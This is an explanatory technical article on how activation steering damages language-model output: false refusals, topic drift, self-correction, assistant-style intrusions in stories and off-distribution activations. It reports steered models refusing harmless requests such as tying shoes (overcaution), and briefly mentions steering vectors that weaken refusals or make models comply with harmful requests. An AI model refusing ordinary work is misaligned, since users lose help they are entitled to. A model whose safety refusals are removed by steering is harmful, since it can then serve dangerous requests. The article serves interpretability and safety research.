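Steering can cause false refusals if the vector promotes refusal. Research that Balp-Straffon and colleagues cite traces refusal largely to a single direction in activation space, which suggests that steering along it should make a model refuse harmless requests too. In an example from the forum post *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, subtracting a vector that had weakened refusals made Qwen-14B-Chat decline to explain how to tie shoes, saying that this was dangerous. With a second such vector subtracted, the model said, partly in Chinese, that it didn't know how. The post prints only a few replies and doesn't report how often such replies occurred.

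A vector for something else can also promote refusal if it points partly the same way. The size of the unintended push is

push toward refusal = α · ‖v‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the steering vector and the refusal direction. Suppose an added vector has a length of 8. If the cosine is 0.3, it pushes the activation 2.4 units toward refusal. Two random directions in Llama 3.1 8B's activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in either direction, so a random vector of the same length would contribute only about 0.1. The unintended push grows in step with α, and an overlap that has no visible effect at low strength could cause refusals at high strength.

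Balp-Straffon and colleagues may have encountered such an overlap when they steered Llama 3.1 8B to follow the developer over the user. They note that earlier attempts to train models to do this often increased refusals, and suggest that the two behaviours may share part of their internal representation. The direction they tried that best separated the two outcomes in the activations introduced refusals and repetition, and raised the share of good-quality replies that obeyed the developer only from 13.2% to 15.6%. They don't report how many replies were refusals or measure the overlap, and they steered one model on four types of conflict.

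A better direction, the average of four vectors, each from one type of conflict, raised the share to 53.0%. Even so, the replies sometimes sounded like refusals at high strength. In one example, the developer wanted the reply to begin with "Hello" and the user wanted "Greetings". The steered model wrote "Hello", added "I can't engage in conversation", then gave a short explanation of photosynthesis. The unsteered explanation was about 400 words long. A search for refusal phrases would flag the steered reply, although it answers the question.

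Strong steering does not generally make models more likely to refuse. Cao and colleagues summarise earlier research in which steering with random vectors and SAE features made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction, and strength alone cannot explain a rise in refusals.

### Answers that change the subject

A vector can change the subject of a reply even when it represents only grammar. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B toward a particular verb tense or aspect (whether an action is complete or ongoing). The researchers compared each successfully steered text with the unsteered one using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning that gives identical texts a score of 1.

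| Task | Average similarity to the unsteered text |
|---|---|
| Write any sentence | 0.56 |
| Repeat a given sentence | 0.69 |
| Put a given sentence into another tense or aspect | 0.77 |

The paper suggests that the two guided tasks, whose prompts also contained worked examples, left less room for the content to change. Changing the tense alters some of the words, so even a correct output should not be expected to score perfectly. The score of 0.56 is hard to interpret without a lower reference point, such as the score for two unrelated sentences.

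In one example, the unsteered Llama wrote a present-tense sentence about the sun shining brightly in the sky. When steered toward the present tense, it instead wrote about a 25-year-old man at a university in the United States, even though the original sentence needed no change. The vector probably made an opening such as "I am" more likely than "The sun", and the model continued the sentence from that opening.

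The request was for a random sentence, so the new sentence still meets it despite the change of topic. In the repetition task, a similar change breaks the instruction. When asked to repeat "He has thought about this" while steered toward the past tense, the model wrote "He had not thought about anything else."

The damage depended on when the researchers steered the model. When they steered only the token just before the verb, the model correctly changed "It is snowing" to "It was snowing". When they steered throughout the reply, it wrote "It was a day". This part of the study covers only two tenses, with three examples for each guided task.

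Balp-Straffon and colleagues report an error that changed the advice as well as the tense. The developer had asked for the present tense and the user for the past, and the question was about saving money on a tight budget. At a strength of 5, the model switched to the future tense and wrote, "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money". The automatic check counted this as present tense because it looked only for past-tense verbs. A check for signs of the present tense would have caught the wrong tense, but not the reversal of the advice.

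### Models that correct themselves

A steered model sometimes writes in its reply that it has gone off topic. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, measured how often this happens in five Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They asked 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and steered every token of the reply with an SAE feature unrelated to the question. They excluded the 100 features most active in the model's normal answer and, where features had labels, the more abstract ones, because an off-topic reply about Hawaiian tourism is easier to recognise than one with an unusual tone.

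A judging model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each reply wherever the steered model explicitly started again, with a phrase such as "Wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. The researchers set the steering strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average score of 30 on first attempts. The calibration is only approximate because most first attempts were either largely on topic or completely derailed.

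When steered, Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 replies, and its last attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8%. The four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of replies and improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 trials. In one example, the 70B model explained probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation. The score rose from 0 to 75, although the new answer included an irrelevant law of optics.

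The result also occurs with vectors other than SAE features. With vectors made from the activations for random Wikipedia titles, the 70B model restarted and improved in 3.6% of replies (about 10 of 278, confidence interval 2.0% to 6.5%).

Restarts occur only at moderate strengths. Weak steering leaves the answer on topic, so there is nothing to correct, and strong steering reduces the text to repetition, so the model cannot write a coherent correction. McKenzie and colleagues tested ten strengths on the 70B model, applying each one uniformly to all features. Restarts peaked at 2.7% slightly below the typical calibrated strength, and successful corrections peaked at 1.0%. With about 226 replies per strength, that is roughly six restarts and two successes, which supports the general pattern but is too few to identify the best strength precisely. The rates were also lower than in the main experiment,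 because a uniform strength is too strong for some features and too weak for others.

Off-topic text is enough to prompt a restart, so a restart doesn't show that the model has detected the vector in its own activations. McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered 70B model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic replies and let it continue. It corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of the corrections improved the answer. On the same questions, the steered model corrected itself in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those corrections worked.

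It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic after a restart while the vector is still active. The researchers compared relevance scores for three kinds of steered text from 447 episodes.

| Steered text | Average relevance |
|---|---|
| Continuation with no helpful text before it | 8.7 |
| Continuation after an on-topic passage from the unsteered model | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

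Earlier on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the corrective wording may be an especially helpful context, or that the restart may engage some internal mechanism. Selection could also contribute. The paper's definition includes only episodes in which the last attempt beat the first, so the model's own corrections may have entered the comparison because they went well. The other continuations were not filtered this way.

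The search for an internal mechanism gave mixed results. Switching off 26 SAE features that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic answers reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features with similar activity did not reduce them. But only about half of the 26 were more active on off-topic text, so together they are not a simple detector of off-topic text.

Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track raised the 70B model's restart rate to 31.7% and the share of all its replies that improved to 14.8%. Training Llama 3.1 8B on invented examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but they were no more likely to succeed.

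The difference between the 70B model and the others may not be due to size. The researchers steered the 70B model at layer 33 of 80 and the 8B model at layer 19 of 32, which left the larger model proportionally more layers to compensate. They chose layer 33 partly because self-correction was clearer there, although the SAE had been trained on layer 50. All the models ran with a repetition penalty of 1.1, which may have helped them leave the steered topic.

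These figures cover only corrections that the model states explicitly. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for recoveries without a stated correction, but it was unreliable. A human rater gave an average of 3.3 to replies that the judge had scored 8 or more out of 10. One of the judge's errors was counting replies written entirely in another language as recoveries.

### Assistant text inside a story

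In long stories, the model can break off the fiction and write like a chatbot. Wei and colleagues had Llama 3.2 3B continue Conrad's sea story from its own recent output, and found this assistant-style text almost exclusively when they used steering. It included apologies for earlier replies, questions to the user and crisis-hotline messages. In one passage, the model wrote that the story contained "multiple instances of the phrase" "The world" and might need editing, then went back to the captain in the water.

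Some of the intrusions were refusals. The model wrote that it could not fulfil a request to physically injure someone, although nobody had made such a request. The violence in its storm scenes is a likely trigger, since steering toward a storm encourages violent scenes, which safety training teaches the model to avoid. If so, the vector caused the refusal indirectly, through the text the model had generated, and need not overlap with a refusal direction.

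With or without steering, the text sometimes drifted far from the story's world. In one passage the first mate walked through knee-deep snow, and in another two invented characters watched twin moons set. Generating at length from the model's own output is enough to cause such failures. In the longest runs, of 8,464 passages, a judging model rated 79% to 92% of them degenerate, and that range includes unsteered runs.

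Wei and colleagues tried to prevent the failures with another steering vector, the average activation for Conrad's paragraphs minus the average for degenerate passages. They tested it on 1,800 stretches of ten passages, each with at least two degenerate ones, and asked the judge whether the next passage was clean.

| Intervention | Change in clean passages, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
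| Steer away from degenerate text at all times | +1.8 | −0.9 to +4.4 |
| Detect a bad passage and generate it again | +14.6 | +12.0 to +17.3 |
| Detect a bad passage and steer the new attempt | +13.7 | +10.9 to +16.4 |

Always-on steering made no clear difference, and regenerating with steering worked no better than regenerating without it. The detector was a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Regeneration helped most when the earlier text contained assistant-style intrusions (+19.0 points) and least when it contained incoherent language (+5.3).

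Steering harder against degeneration made the text worse. Without steering, 83% of continuations from degenerate passages were clean, compared with 78% at a norm ratio of 0.05 and 10% at 0.5. The probe still rated strong steering in the middle layers as successful, perhaps because the vector moves activations toward the region that the probe associates with Conrad's prose, regardless of the text's content.

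Using the probe to reject bad passages throughout the longest runs cut the share of degenerate text to between 19% and 50%, but the story then followed its planned sequence of calm and storm less closely. In runs of 529 passages, the rank correlation between planned and measured intensity fell from 0.96 to 0.79. Text that had drifted from the story often registered as calm, so rejecting it left few candidates for the quiet scenes.

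## Does leaving the usual range of activations explain the damage?

Researchers often trace loops, garbled words and unrequested Chinese to the same cause. They argue that strong steering produces off-distribution activations, which are unlike those the model produces on ordinary text. Some papers call these activations "off-manifold", after the mathematical term for a surface that may curve through a larger space.

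The argument has four steps. Ordinary activations fill only a limited region of activation space. Strong steering pushes an activation out of that region. The later layers handle this unfamiliar input badly because training has fitted them only to activations inside the region. The model then chooses poor tokens, and the text degrades. We can observe the degraded text, but it supports the first three steps only if nothing else could have caused it.

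### The region that ordinary activations fill

The best evidence for a limited region comes from Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained a diffusion model, a kind of network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples and that usually produces images. Their version produces activations. They recorded one billion residual-stream activations at the middle layer of Llama models reading web pages, then mixed each one with random noise:

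zₜ = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·ε

Here z₀ is the real activation, ε is the noise, and t is the share of noise, from 0 to 1. The diffusion model learned to predict the direction toward the noise, given the mixture. It can start from pure noise and remove it in small steps until an activation remains.

The researchers compared these activations with real ones using the Fréchet distance, which measures how much two sets differ in their averages and spread. Even two samples of real activations differ slightly, so the distance between them is the lowest value to expect.

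| Compared with 50,000 real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations (the floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Activations generated from noise | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Real activations rebuilt by an SAE | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The generated activations were closer to real ones than the SAE's reconstructions were, even though the SAE had real activations as input. For Llama 8B, the distance was still more than twice the floor. Ordinary activations therefore follow a pattern that a network can learn, at least roughly.

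The results don't show what shape the region has. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume that ordinary activations lie on or near a set with far fewer dimensions than the full activation space. They don't estimate how many dimensions it has, and they acknowledge that the assumption may fail for very large or diverse models.

The usual range also depends on which texts are used to define it. Luo and colleagues used web documents of at most 2,048 tokens. A very long conversation might produce activations unlike any in that sample, and the model might still handle them well. An activation outside the range is therefore only a possible sign of damage.

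### Measuring distance without reading the text

Explaining broken text by off-distribution activations is circular if the text is the only evidence that the activations are off-distribution. Testing the explanation requires a measure computed from the activations themselves.

Adding the same vector to every activation shifts their average but leaves their spread unchanged. The Fréchet distance between the original and steered activations then equals the squared length of the added vector, whatever its direction, so it adds no information beyond the norm ratio.

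A better measure accounts for how much ordinary activations vary in each direction. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. A push of length 5 is half a standard deviation along the first, well within the normal range, but 50 standard deviations along the second. The Mahalanobis distance applies this scaling to all directions together, but it treats the activations as a single cloud, so it would miss a gap in the middle.

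Luo and colleagues note that researchers have used the error of image diffusion models to judge how typical an image is. As an idea for future work, they suggest that a high error from the diffusion model on an activation might mean that the activation is unusual.

Another option is to alter the activations while the model reads a fixed text, and record how much worse it predicts each next token. The model generates no text, so repetition loops cannot distort the result. But this measures how badly the later layers process the altered activations, and a vector can also worsen predictions by making the wrong words more likely.

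A detector that looks along only one direction can miss the problem entirely, as Wei and colleagues' probe for Conrad's prose did.

Most of the evidence that strong steering pushes activations outside their usual range is indirect. The comparison of vector lengths in *FearCaut-Qwen* fits the idea, and so does Izawa and colleagues' finding that adding a persona vector does more damage than subtracting it, but neither study measured whether the steered activations left that range.

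### A formula for declining validity

Xu and colleagues give the argument a mathematical form. For each prompt, they prepare two answers, one that expresses the target concept and one that expresses its opposite, such as a glowing and a damning restaurant review. They then calculate two quantities from the probabilities that the model assigns to these answers, A⁺ and A⁻:

preference = log( P(A⁺) / P(A⁻) )

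utility = log( U / (1 − U) ), where U = P(A⁺) + P(A⁻)

Preference measures how far the model leans toward the concept. Utility is meant to measure whether the model can still do the task, whichever answer it favors. In an invented example, the answers for and against the concept have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 without steering, which gives a preference of 1.1 and a utility of −3.2. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.012 and 0.001, preference rises to 2.5 and utility falls to −4.3.

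The link to the region is a validity factor, D, which is close to 1 for activations near it and shrinks toward 0 with distance. With k for the vector's pull toward the concept, the model is

preference(α) = (kα + c)·D(α) + b

utility(α) = u·D(α) + b′

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

The constants c and u describe the unsteered activation, b and b′ are offsets, and α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation comes closest to the region. L and p set how quickly validity declines. In a simple case with k = 1, L = 4, p = 1 and the remaining constants in the preference formula set to zero, validity is 0.8 at α = 1, 0.5 at α = 2 and 0.06 at α = 8. Preference rises to 1.0 at α = 2 and falls to 0.47 at α = 8. The formula reproduces the familiar result that the concept fades again once the text collapses.

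Xu and colleagues assume that the region exists, that validity falls with distance from it, that this distance grows with steering strength on average, and that falling validity accounts for most of the lost ability. They also treat the steering direction as nearly perpendicular to the direction that represents task ability. They chose the formula for D because it is smooth and declines gradually.

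They measured how preference and utility change with steering strength in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using questions about psychopathy, questions about power-seeking and ten *AxBench* concepts. Preference changed in proportion to strength near zero, then bent and flattened. Utility peaked near zero, fell on both sides and levelled off. The same shapes appeared when they changed the models' weights instead of adding a vector. The fitted formulas explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings.

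A close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. D has separate constants for positive and negative strengths, so the preference curve has nine adjustable numbers and the utility curve has eight. With that many, it is easy to match a smooth curve that has one bend or one peak. The distance from the region enters only through these fitted constants, so the fit does not show that the activations moved away from the region.

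The theory in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* also predicts the shape of the utility curve, using a simplified model that has no normal region. Its prediction loss is U-shaped, and turned upside down it roughly matches the curve that Xu and colleagues found. To separate the two theories, an experiment would have to measure distance from the normal region directly and show that it predicts damage better than strength does.

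The formula also conflicts with its own assumption that validity falls as soon as steering begins, because D peaks at α₀. If α₀ is 2, with L = 4 and p = 1, validity is only 0.5 without steering and rises to 1 at α = 2. The fit therefore allows moderate steering to bring an activation closer to the region than it was at the start.

Utility is also a narrow measure, because it tracks the probability of two prewritten answers. If steering made the model write a different but good review, those answers would become less likely and utility would fall. A fluent change of subject and gibberish can get the same utility score.

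Xu and colleagues also used their analysis to design a training method for steering vectors. The method keeps both answers probable while widening the gap between them. On the *AxBench* concepts, Gemma scored a harmonic mean of 1.65 with the trained vector and 1.06 with a difference of averages. The training objective contains no term for distance from the region, so the method's success doesn't test the explanation.

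### Moving steered activations back

Luo and colleagues ran a more demanding test with their diffusion model. They steered an activation, moved it back toward the normal region, and checked whether the text recovered. At the steered layer, they added the steering vector, then mixed the result half and half with random noise (t = 0.5). The diffusion model removed the noise in 20 steps, and the later layers processed the cleaned activation.

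The noise hides fine detail, and the diffusion model fills it back in from what it learned about ordinary activations. This repair removes more of a push along directions in which ordinary activations vary less. In a simplified calculation, ordinary activations follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ along some direction, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The repair then keeps, on average, a share σ/√(1 + σ²) of a push along that direction. This share is 95% if σ is 3, 71% if σ is 1 and 10% if σ is 0.1.

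In their main test on Llama 8B, Luo and colleagues steered the base model with 500 randomly chosen SAE features at varying strengths. A judging model rated each output from 0 to 2 for concept and for fluency, and the researchers traced the best combinations of the two ratings. With the repair, concept ratings were higher at the same level of fluency.

The repair also shortens the push, so the results need to be compared at equal fluency. A shorter push alone would only have given more fluency and less of the concept, along the original trade-off. The repair improved the trade-off itself. In one example, a feature for scientific testing made the model keep repeating "the determination of the method for". With the repair, the model wrote a sentence that recommended following the "National Association of Official Testing Methods".

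Luo and colleagues obtained similar results with vectors for three character traits in Llama 8B Instruct, although they had trained the diffusion model on the base version. For Llama 1B, they trained diffusion models with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters and used each one to repair text steered toward positive sentiment. The diffusion models that had learned the activations better also gave better steering. The repair helped most when the added vector was at least as long as a typical activation.

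This is the strongest evidence that leaving the region causes some of the damage. Every repair added noise, so noise alone does not explain why the better-trained diffusion models did better. Fresh noise at every token might still explain some of the improvement more simply, by interrupting loops as random sampling does. A control that changed each activation by the same amount in a random direction would show how much the noise contributes.

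Considerable damage remained after the repair. For the evil trait, Luo and colleagues print replies at a matched fluency score of 34 out of 100, which the vector alone reached at a strength of 2 and the repaired version at 3. Asked about punishing criminals, the repaired model wrote that it would happen "in the manner one of fear, agony". Asked about digital privacy, it wrote a grammatical sentence about listening to screams. The first reply has broken syntax and the second barely addresses the question, though both are selected examples.

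The repair is also slightly harmful by itself. Applying it to unsteered activations while Llama 8B processed ordinary text raised the model's loss by 0.051, or its perplexity by about 5%. For the Instruct version, perplexity rose by about 9%. Passing the activations through an SAE did more harm, raising the base model's perplexity by about 22%.

The more basic limit is that the diffusion model repairs each token's activation without using the rest of the text. An activation about the Golden Gate Bridge is ordinary, since the language model produces many like it when processing text about San Francisco. In a pretzel recipe it is wrong only because of its context, which the diffusion model has no information about. Luo and colleagues list both the single-token design and the lack of conditioning on the unsteered activation as limitations.

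### A model that drops unusual components

The later layers of an ordinary transformer receive whatever the steering vector adds. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) built a model whose layers filter their input. In the largest version, which has 1.3 billion parameters, each layer has a bottleneck before its feed-forward block, the part that processes each token separately. For each token, the bottleneck selects 48 directions from a fixed set of tens of thousands, rewrites the incoming activation as a weighted sum of them, and discards the rest of the activation.

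Mack and colleagues propose that this protects the model from over-steering. If steering adds components outside the 48 strongest, the next bottleneck drops them before they can disturb the calculation. They compared the model with an ordinary transformer of the same size and nearly the same skill at predicting text, which they steered with SAE features. They tested 100 simple concepts, such as religion and war, with 30 news story openings for each.

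The bottleneck model reached a peak concept rating of about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with about 0.18 for the ordinary model. The bottleneck model's fluency also fell much more slowly as steering strength increased. Both ratings are very low, so the comparison mostly concerns weak steering effects in small models.

Mack and colleagues also steered the two models differently. They steered the bottleneck model at many layers with strengths of 2 to 10, and the ordinary model at one layer with strengths of 20 to 75, because each method had worked best for its model in early trials. This fairly compares what each model can do, but it does not show why they differ, because several small pushes might do less harm than one large push in any transformer.

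The software also steered the two models at different places. In the ordinary model, it added a vector to the residual stream. In the bottleneck model, it edited the chosen directions and their weights inside the bottlenecks, which then rescaled the result to the length of the original input. That rescaling stops the edit from making the input longer, and it could limit damage even if no later layer discarded anything. The bottlenecks do not protect the attention heads, which still read the full residual stream.

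Mack and colleagues did not check whether later bottlenecks drop the unusual components. They could test this by steering both models at one layer with the same norm ratio and measuring how much of the added vector remains in the later bottlenecks.

### Damage without an unusual activation

Some failures can occur without activations leaving their usual range. At extreme steering strengths, a model's next-token probabilities no longer depend on the prompt. Normalisation and a steering vector that dominates the activation are enough to cause this.

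Suppose the steering vector is a real activation, recorded while the model read a sentence about ships. At a large enough α, every steered token has almost the same activation as the recorded one after normalisation. The later layers receive a familiar input, but the reply loses all connection with the question. An activation can be normal by itself and still ruin the text by replacing information the model needed.

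Topic fixation may be a milder case. Fluent text about a bridge suggests that the later layers are working normally on activations that would suit a different prompt. If so, the activations' distance from their usual range should change little during fixation and rise sharply when the text becomes garbled. Most measures of this distance treat each token separately, so testing this would require one that scores activations in context.

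Unsteered models also get stuck in loops, so a loop is not by itself evidence of unusual activations. A loop can also cause them, because the activations for a reply containing fifty copies of one word may well look as unusual as the text. An experimenter who measured distance from the usual range only in the broken part of a reply would find a strong link between distance and looping but learn nothing about how the loop began. To learn that, the experimenter has to measure the tokens just before the first repeat.

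Steering can also change a model's answers with almost no sign of damage. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct six worked maths problems in English, followed by a problem in one of 12 other languages. They added a vector for the language of the final problem to tokens in the prompt. Average accuracy rose from 61.0% to 65.9%.

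They then measured the perplexity of the replies under the unsteered model. Steered replies had on average 1.009 times the perplexity of unsteered ones, with a range from 0.994 to 1.031 across the languages. The lowest ratio was for Japanese, which is puzzling because no steering setting had improved accuracy in Japanese in earlier trials, so the method should have left it unsteered, with a ratio of exactly 1. Without Japanese, the average is 1.010.

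The ratio alone would be weak evidence of healthy text. The model always chose the most likely token, so nearly all its replies had a perplexity close to 1, as repetitive text would. The higher accuracy shows that the replies were not broken. The gain was only 4.9 percentage points, or about four of the 84 test problems per language. Kirtane and Huang had also chosen the steering strength for each language based on accuracy, which would have ruled out any setting that did serious damage.

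Kirtane and Huang conclude that steering did not move the outputs away from the model's natural distribution. This conclusion concerns the text, and the activations inside the prompt may still have been unusual. Random vectors of the same length gave an average accuracy of 62.4%, slightly above the unsteered 61.0%, which suggests that a moderate displacement can be harmless, although the researchers had tuned their settings in the same way. How far an activation can move before the later layers fail has not been measured, and the answer probably differs between directions.

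### Telling the causes apart

The same broken text can have several causes, so each pattern needs a different check. The table combines the mechanisms from the earlier sections with the question of whether the activations were unusual.

| Pattern | What it suggests | What else could cause it | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition loop | The vector makes one token dominant at every step | An early repeat that reinforces itself, as in unsteered models | Record the token's probability before its first appearance. If it is already high, the vector is responsible. |
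| Topic fixation | Ordinary activations that do not fit the prompt | Earlier mentions that keep the topic going | Give the reply so far to the unsteered model as new input and see whether it stays on the topic |
| Garbled text | Activations outside the usual region | Earlier garbled text, or a few word fragments with very high logits | At the first bad token, measure the scaled distance from ordinary activations and the entropy of the next-token probabilities |
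| Language drift | Damage to the signal that keeps the reply in its language | A vector that favours foreign words for its concept | Repeat with random vectors of the same length, on prompts in two languages |
| False refusal | A vector that points partly toward refusal | Alarming text that the model has already written | Measure the angle between the two directions, then let the unsteered model continue the same text |
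| Early ending | A raised logit for the token that ends a reply | A length limit, or a short answer that the model would give anyway | Compare the end token's probability at each step with and without steering |
| Unrelated answer | A dominant vector that has displaced information about the prompt | An unusual opening word that the model then continues sensibly | Steer two different prompts and compare their first next-token probabilities. Nearly identical values mean that the prompt has lost its influence. |
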